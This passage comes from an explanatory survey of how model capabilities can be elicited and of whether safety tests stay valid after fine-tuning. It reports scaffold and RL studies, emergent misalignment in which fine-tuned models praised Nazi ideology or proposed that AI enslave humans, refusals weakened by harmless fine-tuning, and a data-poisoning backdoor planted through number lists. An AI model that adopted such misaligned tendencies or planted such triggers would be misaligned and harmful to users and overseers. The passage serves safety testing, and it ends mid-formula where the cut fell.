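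This is good causal evidence because the task stayed the same while the model's prior knowledge changed. The experimenters knew the skill was there because they had taught it, as with the hidden abilities that researchers planted in models for *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Inferring a latent ability from a low EDL is harder when nobody knows what a model learned in pretraining. Planning a laboratory procedure, for example, may combine many skills, some latent and some absent. The companion study also tested only models with at most 14 billion weights.

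A tester also has to fine-tune the model before calculating EDL, which limits its practical use. EDL would be more useful if a short training run could predict the result of a long one, but whether one can is still an open question, according to Donoway and colleagues.

### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so it might seem able only to repeat more often what it could already do. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

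pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The next table shows an invented benchmark of two problems, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model (invented example) | p on problem A | p on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is about four times as accurate on a single attempt but can no longer solve problem B.

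In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in Qwen2.5 and Llama models on mathematics, and in Qwen-based models on programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made correct solutions more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning.

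Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it solved in less than 5% of attempts, and found at least one with sound reasoning for 24 of the problems. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

By contrast, a Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, did better than the original at every number of attempts. Someone who can collect such solutions can therefore use this method, known as distillation, to teach a model abilities that reinforcement learning alone did not produce in these experiments.

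Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged training increased the range of problems a model could solve. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes evidence that models can also learn to combine skills. Researchers taught models separate functions, such as f and g, but never showed them f(g(x)). With reinforcement learning, the models learned the combination and could apply it in new settings.

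Two more studies support this. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) trained models on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers and with solution structures not seen in training. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems made by joining two problems, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-weight model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and a 30-billion-weight model scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. These scores are averages over eight attempts, so they don't rule out that the original models could have solved the same problems with hundreds of attempts.

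*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a method that raised the scores of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models both with one attempt per problem (pass@1) and with 256 (pass@256). The method first used a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit, then used reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model had learned. The new abilities may therefore have come from the teacher, as in distillation.

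In a controlled experiment, reinforcement learning produced no new strategies. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles with scrambled symbols. Some versions learned to work forwards from the start, some to work backwards from the result, and some to do both. Reinforcement learning on harder puzzles raised the accuracy of the versions with both methods to at least 95%, mainly because they learned which method suited which puzzle. Versions with only one method stopped improving at about 60% or 50%.

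The newest evidence suggests the result depends on the task, the training data and the original model. Cheng and colleagues (October 2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. As in Yue and colleagues' study, the most common pattern was a higher pass@1 with a lower pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the original models rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On CodeContests, a programming benchmark, adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training data reversed the direction of the change in its pass@1024.

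They also compared the strategies in Qwen's solutions to 240 questions, with 16 attempts per question before training and 16 after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. This is weak evidence that those strategies were new, because a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts about 44% of the time.

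Even a large rise in pass@1024 doesn't prove that a model has gained a new ability. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, pass@1024 rises from about 10% to almost 100%, although the original model could already solve it occasionally. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can either widen or narrow the range of problems it solves in a fixed number of attempts. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as new. A tester who can make only 1,000 attempts will probably miss a solution that appears once in 10,000, even though the model can produce it.

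Qu (November 2026) proposes measuring, before training, how often the model produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step separately. If complete solutions already appear, reinforcement learning can make them more frequent. If the model can do the steps but rarely or never combines them, it has to learn the combination. If it can't do some of the steps, it probably needs to learn those first from other data.

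Qu tested the idea on artificial tasks with three small language models. Some versions could do every step reliably but didn't improve with reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. After a modest amount of supervised training on complete solutions, they succeeded occasionally, and reinforcement learning then led to large gains. If a model can do every step of a dangerous task but never completes the task, testers should therefore try fine-tuning it on a few complete solutions before reporting that it lacks the ability.

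## How much can a model's scores rise after it is tested?

After a model is tested, its developer and users can keep finding better prompts, tools, scaffolds and training methods. To choose a safety margin that allows for these improvements, testers need an estimate of how much scores tend to rise.

### Gains measured in computing power

Points on different benchmarks are hard to compare, because seven points on a mathematics test may represent a very different amount of progress from seven points on a test of factual knowledge. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted improvements on different benchmarks into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more computing power the developer would have had to use in pretraining to get the same improvement.

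Suppose a model pretrained with computing power C reaches a certain score with the help of an enhancement, such as a better prompt. If a model without the enhancement would need C′ to reach that score, the gain is C′/C. Scores often rise by a roughly constant number of points each time the computing power grows tenfold. If a tenfold increase adds g points and the enhancement adds d points, then

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(d/g)

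When tenfold computing power adds 10 points, an enhancement that adds 7 points has a gain of 10^0.7, or about 5.

| Points added by the enhancement | Gain if tenfold computing power adds 10 points | Gain if tenfold computing power adds 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 32 |
| 7 | 5 | 3,200 |
| 14 | 25 | 10 million |

The last column shows a weakness of the measure. A huge gain may only mean that more pretraining hardly helps on that benchmark.

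Davidson and colleagues calculated gains from published results and ran no experiments themselves. In one case, a model with about 200 times the pretraining scored 20 points higher on mathematics problems. A better way to train a verifier, a model that checks proposed solutions, added 8 points, so the gain from the better training method was 200^(8/20), or about 8. Often they could calculate only a lower bound. For example, a model with 6 billion weights and a verifier outscored a model with 175 billion weights and no verifier. They estimated that the larger model had taken 26 times as much computing power to train, so the gain from the verifier was more than 26.

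They sorted the enhancements into five categories. The table gives an example of each.

| Category | Example | Estimated gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Training a model to use a web browser | over 13 on factual questions | 0.01% | the same |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
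| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through possible solutions | over 10 on programming | none | 80 times |
| Choice of solution | A verifier that picks the best of 100 attempts | over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | the same |

Epoch AI, which collaborated on the survey, put typical gains at 5 to 30 times. The one-time cost was below 10% of the cost of pretraining for every enhancement, and often below 0.1%. These figures cover only computing power, not the work of developing the methods.

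The individual estimates are rough because researchers who introduce a method tend to test it where it works well, and because some comparisons were between models with different designs and training data. The measure also doesn't work for many agents, since a model without a browser can't browse the web however much pretraining it gets.

It is also unclear how gains combine. Two enhancements each worth 10 times the computing power would together be worth 100 times if their gains multiplied. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the real total was much lower, but few studies had measured enhancements both separately and together. Developers have since built many of these methods into the models they release, and a user can't gain much by asking for step-by-step reasoning from a model that already does it.

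Training models to reason at length was a large later enhancement. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, its first reasoning model, and estimated a gain of about 9 on GPQA Diamond. Across several pairs of models and benchmarks, the central estimate was about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more computing power to train. They showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks.

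Part of that gain came from using more computation for each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking turned on. Epoch AI also had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was based on, so the estimate is rough.

Developers now spend much more on post-training than the survey's figures suggest. A September 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training for GPT-5, using a smaller model. How much a model gains from post-training depends on its pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divided fixed amounts of computing power between pretraining and reinforcement learning for models with 20 million to 680 million weights. When the total was small, using most of it for pretraining worked best, while larger totals favoured a bigger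 share for reinforcement learning. A compute-equivalent gain measured on one model may therefore be wrong for a larger or better-trained one.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In 2024, METR measured how much post-training and scaffolding improved agents based on GPT-4. It used 195 tasks of 12 kinds, including repairing servers, building simple web services and answering difficult science questions with a browser. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point the scores had levelled off. METR had not used any of the tasks to develop its agents.

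The first agent combined GPT-4 as it was after pretraining with a simple scaffold that could run commands and Python programs. Its prompt included an example of an agent at work. METR then put two later versions of GPT-4 into the same scaffold to measure the effect of OpenAI's post-training.

Next, METR kept the June 2023 version and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's format for calling tools and added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. In the final scaffold, GPT-4 proposed eight actions at every step, and a second copy, which METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions, chose among them.

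| Configuration | Success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 after pretraining, simple scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training, simple scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| The same version of GPT-4, METR's best scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training raised the score about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's work added 8 points, which was not a statistically significant increase. If the errors in the scores before and after METR's work were independent, the true increase could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points.

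The result is a good reason to worry about tests of models that have had no post-training. A tester who tried only the pretrained GPT-4 would have reported 5%, when 38% was possible. But the result also gives reason to doubt that scores will later rise by much for a model that its developer has already trained to act as an agent, because METR put considerable effort into its scaffold and got a modest improvement at best.

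METR gave reasons why the figures could be too high or too low. It spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, so a better prompt might have narrowed the first gap. It also chose tasks it expected to be suitably difficult for these agents, which could exaggerate the differences between them. On the other hand, METR had to fine-tune GPT-4 through OpenAI's service, which offered only supervised training, and it did not try some obvious methods, such as training on human demonstrations. OpenAI is also less likely to have trained the model in dangerous skills, so those may have more room for improvement than the skills tested here.

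The experiment also could not include methods developed after it. OpenAI introduced o1 later that year, and reasoning training produced much larger gains than METR had achieved with scaffolds.

### Can a scaffold matter more than the model?

Some of the strongest evidence for large scaffold effects comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which publishes the accuracy and cost of agents on several benchmarks. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) analysed its results for 18 models. Differences between benchmarks and in the cost of each run together explained about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the scaffold's identity to the analysis explained more of the remaining variation than adding the model's identity did.

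In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. It could also change which models ranked higher. On GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for a general assistant, a pair of models had only about a 58% chance of keeping the same order under two different scaffolds, compared with 50% if the order were random.

This does not mean that a better scaffold usually raises a score more than a better model does. Stronger models tend to cost more to run, so accounting for cost reduces the difference between them. Most comparisons were also between one general-purpose scaffold and scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledged that a different baseline would have changed many of their results, and that the specialised scaffolds might not work as well on other tasks.

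*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that avoids some of these problems. The experiment ran five models on 139 GAIA questions in three scaffolds, with three attempts per question in each. The first scaffold, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second gives the model separate roles as planner, actor and rater, and the third has it write a complete plan before it starts.

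| Model | Gap between best and worst scaffold, easier questions | Gap on harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the harder questions, Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but among the Claude models this was true only on the easier questions.

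The exact size of the gaps is uncertain. The figures leave out runs that failed because the testing software could not handle an error code from Anthropic's service. When Starace counted those runs as wrong answers, the gap for Opus on harder questions fell from 28 to 14 points. The ReAct scaffold also had different tools from the other two, including a full browser instead of web search, so its results reflect the tools as well as the loop. Chance alone produces some difference between the best and worst of three scores, and it may account for most of GPT-5.5's gaps.

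Starace also turned reasoning off for every model to save money. With reasoning on, a model may do much of its own planning, so a scaffold that makes it plan could add less in ordinary use.

### Smaller effects in programming

Tests of programming agents have mostly found smaller differences in accuracy. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 command-line tasks in three free scaffolds. The choice of scaffold changed each model's pass rate by no more than 8 points, but the scaffolds differed greatly in how many tokens they used.

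| Scaffold | Pass rate, Qwen | Pass rate, MiniMax | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. It took only slightly more turns, so most of the difference was in the number of tokens per turn. Part of the difference may come from how the scaffolds count tokens, since they report them differently.

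The small differences in pass rate are weaker evidence than they seem. Each of the 50 tasks is worth 2 points, and the interval for the 8-point gap extends from zero to 18 points. Vats and Golev also gave all three scaffolds nearly the same instructions, including a guide to debugging and testing, which made the comparison fairer but removed one way scaffolds normally differ.

In an earlier test on Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one scaffold and 57.8% in another. The number of input tokens differed 65-fold between the two.

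METR has compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Its main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. This measure is fairly stable. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software in January, the new estimates for 14 models generally stayed within the earlier margins of error.

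In February 2026, METR found no clear advantage for either commercial scaffold, Claude Code or Codex. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, close to the 50% expected if the two scaffolds were equally good. GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5% of samples when compared with Triframe, METR's scaffold in which copies of the model propose several actions and rate them.

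To check whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, METR raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million, but the estimate barely changed. Some failures seem to have occurred because the scaffolds were designed to work with a user and the tests had none. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering to do more if the user wanted. METR thought that small changes, such as a prompt telling the agents not to give up early, might improve both scaffolds moderately.

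In a more recent test, the simplest scaffold did at least as well as the others with every model. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) ran four models on 58 chains of programming tasks with mini-swe-agent, a minimal scaffold, and then with three others. The differences in success rate from mini-swe-agent ranged from zero for GPT-5.6 in OpenHands to a loss of 29.3 points for GLM-5.3-Flash in Codex, and five of the twelve were statistically significant losses.

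### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline, since a model tested with a poor scaffold has more to gain from a new one. Opus could gain 28 points on GAIA because it had done so badly with Starace's ReAct scaffold. METR compared Claude Code and Codex against scaffolds it had already refined, using whichever seemed to suit each model better.

The tasks differ too. Most programming scaffolds let a model run commands and edit files, and it may need little else. GAIA questions can require a model to search the web, read documents and combine what it finds, so the choice of tools and how the agent divides its work may matter more.

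Gundlach and colleagues compared accuracy at a given cost, while METR compared time horizons without adjusting for cost. If two scaffolds perform equally well but one costs 40 times as much, Gundlach and colleagues' method shows a large effect and METR's shows none. Vats and Golev measured both accuracy and token use, and found a large difference only in token use. Such differences matter when the adaptation budget is fixed. At the rates Vats and Golev measured, 10 million tokens would be enough for Qwen to solve about 355 tasks in Goose, but only about 9 in OpenCode.

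Models also differ in how much they have already been trained for agent work. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, collected published scores for fixing software bugs. GPT-4o, an older model, ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 stayed between 73.2% and 77.6%. This fits METR's 2024 finding that there was less to gain after good post-training. In one scaffold, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 added 24 points, more than any scaffold change in these comparisons.

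Training can also make a model dependent on a particular scaffold. For PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues had agents fine-tune small models that scored 7.5% beforehand. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised their score to 20.2% when it worked in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, but only to 7.7% in OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.5 raised it to about 17% in both OpenCode and Anthropic's own scaffold. The OpenCode results come from single runs, but the drop for GPT-5.1 Codex Max is large. A tester who uses one standard scaffold for every model may therefore seriously underestimate some of them.

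### Scaffolds tuned to a task

Larger gains are possible when someone adapts the scaffold to the task, and AI models can now do this work. Typically, a model reads records of an agent's failures, edits the agent's instructions or software, and keeps the changes that help. *HarnessX* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to improve scaffolds for 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Scores rose for all of them except GPT-5.4 on GAIA, and the average gain was 14.5 points. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained the most, including a rise from 53% to 97% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks.

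Some studies of this kind may overstate the improvement. According to *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026), several tune a scaffold on tasks from a benchmark and then report their final result on the same benchmark. As with prompts, some of the gain may then come from luck or apply only to those tasks.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) measured how much of such a gain carries over to other tasks and models. A program improved the Claude Code scaffold for the LongCat-2.0 model, using three tasks about making computer systems run better. The average score rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same type. The rise was 0.03 when GPT-5.5 replaced LongCat-2.0, and there was no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task.

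Gains on new questions can still be substantial. In *Raven* (2026), a program tuned the scaffold for Qwen3.6-27B on one part of each benchmark and tested it on another. Scores rose on all seven benchmarks, by up to 15.4 points, although one benchmark's test part had only 26 tasks. A few rounds of automatic tuning may therefore close more of the elicitation gap than switching to another well-known scaffold.

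### What fine-tuning adds to newer models

Fine-tuning has produced some of the largest recent gains, mostly in small models on narrow tasks. Thinking Machines reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.0% to 83.9% on questions that require web search. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model with the same search tools but no extra training, scored 77.4%.

This result allows a rough estimate of the compute-equivalent gain. The larger model uses about 22 billion of its weights for each token, compared with 4 billion for the smaller one. If both had trained on the same amount of text, pretraining the larger one would have taken about 5.5 times as much computing power, so the gain on this task would be more than 5.5. Thinking Machines also reports that GPT-OSS-120B's score on the APEX-Agents benchmark rose from 5% to 25%. The company uses these results to advertise its training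 service, so they are probably better than typical ones.

Fine-tuning can also help on material outside the training data. *ECP-Bench* (2026) tests models on questions about promoting films, games and music. Training Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion weights on one of these subjects raised their accuracy on others by 5 to 37 points. However, the subjects are closely related, and the smaller model had the largest gain.

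Gains over a developer's finished model tend to be smaller. In PostTrainBench, an agent trained the pretrained version of SmolLM3-3B to score 91% on function calling, compared with 84% for the version its developer had trained to use tools. On difficult science questions, an agent's version of Gemma-3-4B scored 33%, compared with 31% for Google's. Rank and colleagues highlighted these as cases where agents beat the developers. In most other cases, the developers' versions scored much higher.

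A company with more money can change a model much more. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the programming-software company started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights. Cursor continued pretraining the model on a large collection of code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks in the scaffold its customers use. During reinforcement learning, both the model's average score and its best score over several attempts rose. The finished model scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, which Cursor describes as comparable to the best systems. A test of Kimi K2.5 with a budget of a few thousand dollars would not have covered adaptation on this scale.

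There is much less evidence about fine-tuning the strongest closed models. *OraclePhys* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 4,000 examples of a narrow engineering task that includes finding the critical storey of a building. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.30 higher than Claude Opus 4.8 did with 32 worked examples in its prompt. The researchers did not fine-tune Opus, so the experiment didn't measure how much the same training would have improved it.

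## Do safety results still hold after a model is modified?

Adapting a model can change how it behaves toward users as well as its performance on tasks. Some safety tests measure ability, such as whether a model can plan a dangerous experiment. Others measure tendencies, such as how often the model refuses a harmful request, gives bad advice or hides a failure.

If a test shows that a model can do something, the result stays informative after the model is modified, because anyone who still has the original can repeat it. A test of tendency measures how often a model behaves a certain way with a particular set of weights and instructions. If a tester collects 300 independent answers and finds none harmful, the true rate of harmful answers is probably below 1%, since the upper end of a 95% interval is about 3/300. That estimate doesn't apply once someone changes the weights or instructions,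 because none of the 300 answers came from the modified version.

Training on a narrow task can unintentionally change a model's behavior on other tasks, because the model uses largely the same weights for all of them. The loss on a set of coding examples depends only on the code, so training can lower it while altering the model's medical advice. Different changes may also fit the examples equally well. For instance, a model trained to write unsafe code might learn a rule about code alone, or it might become more inclined to harm its users.

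### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of the second outcome is an experiment that Betley and colleagues first reported in February 2025. The journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. The requests didn't mention security, and each response was code with a security weakness, without comment or explanation.

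The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. The researchers also asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model rated each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 100, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. In some answers, the fine-tuned model praised Nazi ideology or proposed that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

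Betley and colleagues trained three control groups of models to find out which feature of the data caused the misalignment. One group learned from secure code. Another learned from the same insecure code as the original models, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for purposes such as teaching. The third learned to comply with harmful requests. None became misaligned in the way the original models did. The second control is the most informative because its code was identical to the original models', so insecure code alone can't explain the effect. They suggest that the effect depends on the intention the examples imply, because an assistant that secretly gives its user unsafe code appears malicious, while one that supplies a requested example doesn't.

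The third control, models trained to comply with harmful requests, matters most for testing. Those models complied without becoming broadly misaligned, whereas models trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned but typically still refused explicit harmful requests. A tester who repeated only a refusal test would therefore probably miss the misalignment in the insecure-code models.

The rate of misaligned answers also depended on the model. It was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and lower for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini than for GPT-4o. So if a weak model passes the test after fine-tuning, that is poor evidence that a stronger model trained on the same data would pass.

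If 20% of a model's answers are misaligned, even a small retest would usually find the problem, since the chance that 20 independent answers are all acceptable is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. But the rate depends on how the tester asks. When Betley and colleagues required answers formatted as Python code, misalignment increased in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had shown none on the ordinary questions.

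The researchers found the same dependence on format with a very different dataset, 14,927 number sequences that GPT-4o had written under an instruction to be evil and misaligned. They left this instruction out of the training data, so the new model was trained only on the numbers, often ones with unpleasant associations such as 666. Misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same layout as the training examples. Two control models, trained on numbers written without the instruction or under an instruction to be helpful, showed almost no misalignment. A company that fine-tunes a model to fill in forms should therefore test its general behaviour inside those forms as well as in ordinary conversation.

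Betley and colleagues caution that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. Most of the training data in this area is also at least partly artificial. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found broad misalignment after training on incorrect answers written by people, but that misalignment was strongly linked to incoherence. This makes it harder to conclude that the model acquired a harmful tendency, because it may have just become worse at answering.

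### Cause and reversal

One early explanation was that emergent misalignment arises from developers' safety training, perhaps because a model that has learned to distinguish good behaviour from bad can easily switch between them. Betley and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model with no such training. After fine-tuning on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers at a high rate, while the same model trained on secure code didn't. The exact rate is uncertain because the questions had to appear inside a programming task, where a harmful answer can also be a piece of insecure code.

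The effect can occur in small models and after small changes to the weights. Turner and colleagues (2025) found it in models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations about extreme sports, and up to 40% of the resulting answers were misaligned. Larger models had higher rates of misalignment, except in the Gemma family. A single rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough to produce the effect, so even a small adaptation can invalidate a safety result.

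Several studies have looked for a shared cause in the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identified a pattern associated with a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this pattern, which then became active on questions unrelated to code. Other researchers reduced misalignment by removing a direction from the activations, and suppressing such patterns during fine-tuning also helped. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation would be, since changing the pattern changed the behaviour.

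Newer work fits this account but adds that the original model matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a moderate to high overlap between the changes fine-tuning made to a model's activations on the training prompts and on the test questions. They could also use activations recorded before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. If this works for other datasets, testers could use it to choose which questions to ask first after a model is modified.

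Stopping training early doesn't look like a dependable way to prevent misalignment. Betley and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct after every ten training steps. The models trained on secure and insecure code began to write different code before step 40, and their alignment scores began to separate around step 40. Coding skill and misalignment then both kept increasing. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run that was better aligned while fitting the training data equally well.

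Further training is more promising. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a relatively small number of harmless examples notably reduced misalignment, even when they came from a different subject. In the same study, emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples in a mixed dataset contained insecure code. These results suggest that the tendency is easy to remove as well as to create. But fewer bad answers to the same questions don't show that the model has returned to its original state, because it may still misbehave in situations the questions don't cover. Betley and colleagues had already trained models that were misaligned only when a particular word appeared in the user's message.

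### Harmless training and refusals

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals even when all the training data is ordinary. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two models on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and responses. They measured how often each model gave a harmful response to a fixed set of harmful requests.

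| Model | Harmful responses before training | After training on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 5% | about 30% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | under 1% | about 16% |

Alpaca's creators weren't trying to remove safeguards, and a customer who fine-tuned a model on similar data would have no obvious reason to repeat the safety tests. High learning rates and small batches generally made the loss of safety worse.

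Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) took this further in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, which argues that poor training settings cause much of the damage. By choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps carefully, they cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% in Llama models without making the models less useful. They identified unsafe responses by searching for standard refusal phrases, which can miscount a response that apologises and then helps, or one that declines in unusual words. The 5% therefore isn't directly comparable with the rates in the table.

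The reply is convincing as advice to someone who controls the training. It is less helpful to a tester who doesn't know which settings a customer will use. A customer who tunes only for accuracy may choose settings that weaken refusals. The experiments show that harmless data can weaken refusals, but they used models that are now several generations old, and the rates may be quite different in current models.

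Careful settings and harmless data address a different problem from emergent misalignment. Models in the Alpaca experiments became more willing to help with harmful requests, while those in the insecure-code experiments usually still refused such requests but gave harmful answers to innocent questions. Someone who modifies a model therefore needs to test it again with both harmful requests and innocent questions.

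### Loss of unrelated abilities

A model can lose skills that its new training doesn't exercise, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Betley and colleagues saw an extreme case when they fine-tuned the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Whether they trained it on secure or insecure code, it answered every question with code, even questions about its wishes or boredom. They had to put each question inside a small web application to get answers they could assess.

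In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*, Luo and colleagues (2023) trained models on one task after another and tracked their knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Models with 1 billion to 7 billion weights generally got worse, and the larger ones in that range lost more, perhaps because they were better to begin with. The method of fine-tuning also matters. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models on programming and mathematics. They found that models trained with LoRA kept their other abilities better than fully fine-tuned models but usually learned the new subject less well.

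A model can seem to have forgotten something when only the way it answers has changed, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos found with their Greek-trained models. Similarly, with the code-writing Qwen model, the web application brought out answers that ordinary questions didn't. Before concluding that an ability is gone, a tester can try another answer format or add a few examples to the prompt.

In a test of dangerous abilities, a model fine-tuned for customer service may fail the chemistry questions because it now answers everything in the style of a support agent. Its low score would be weak evidence about what the model could do after another short round of training, and no evidence about what the original model can do.

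### When clean data strengthens a hidden behaviour

Harmless examples can reverse emergent misalignment, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that mixing them into a suspect dataset as a precaution can increase the risk. They studied backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular feature, called the trigger.

In their clearest experiment, the hidden behaviour was harmless. They told Qwen3-8B to respond only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they trained a fresh copy on these lists alone, it never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael,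 and never when it didn't.

The extra training time doesn't explain this. Training just as long on the 5,000 lists produced no German, and using 20 times as many lists of the same kind produced German in at most 4% of answers. The proportion of lists from each model also mattered. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists came from the German-speaking model, and disappeared when all or none of them did.

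Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a regression, a formula that divides responsibility for an outcome among several features. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose the strength of the hidden behaviour is

behaviour = 3a × (number task present) + b × (Michael present)

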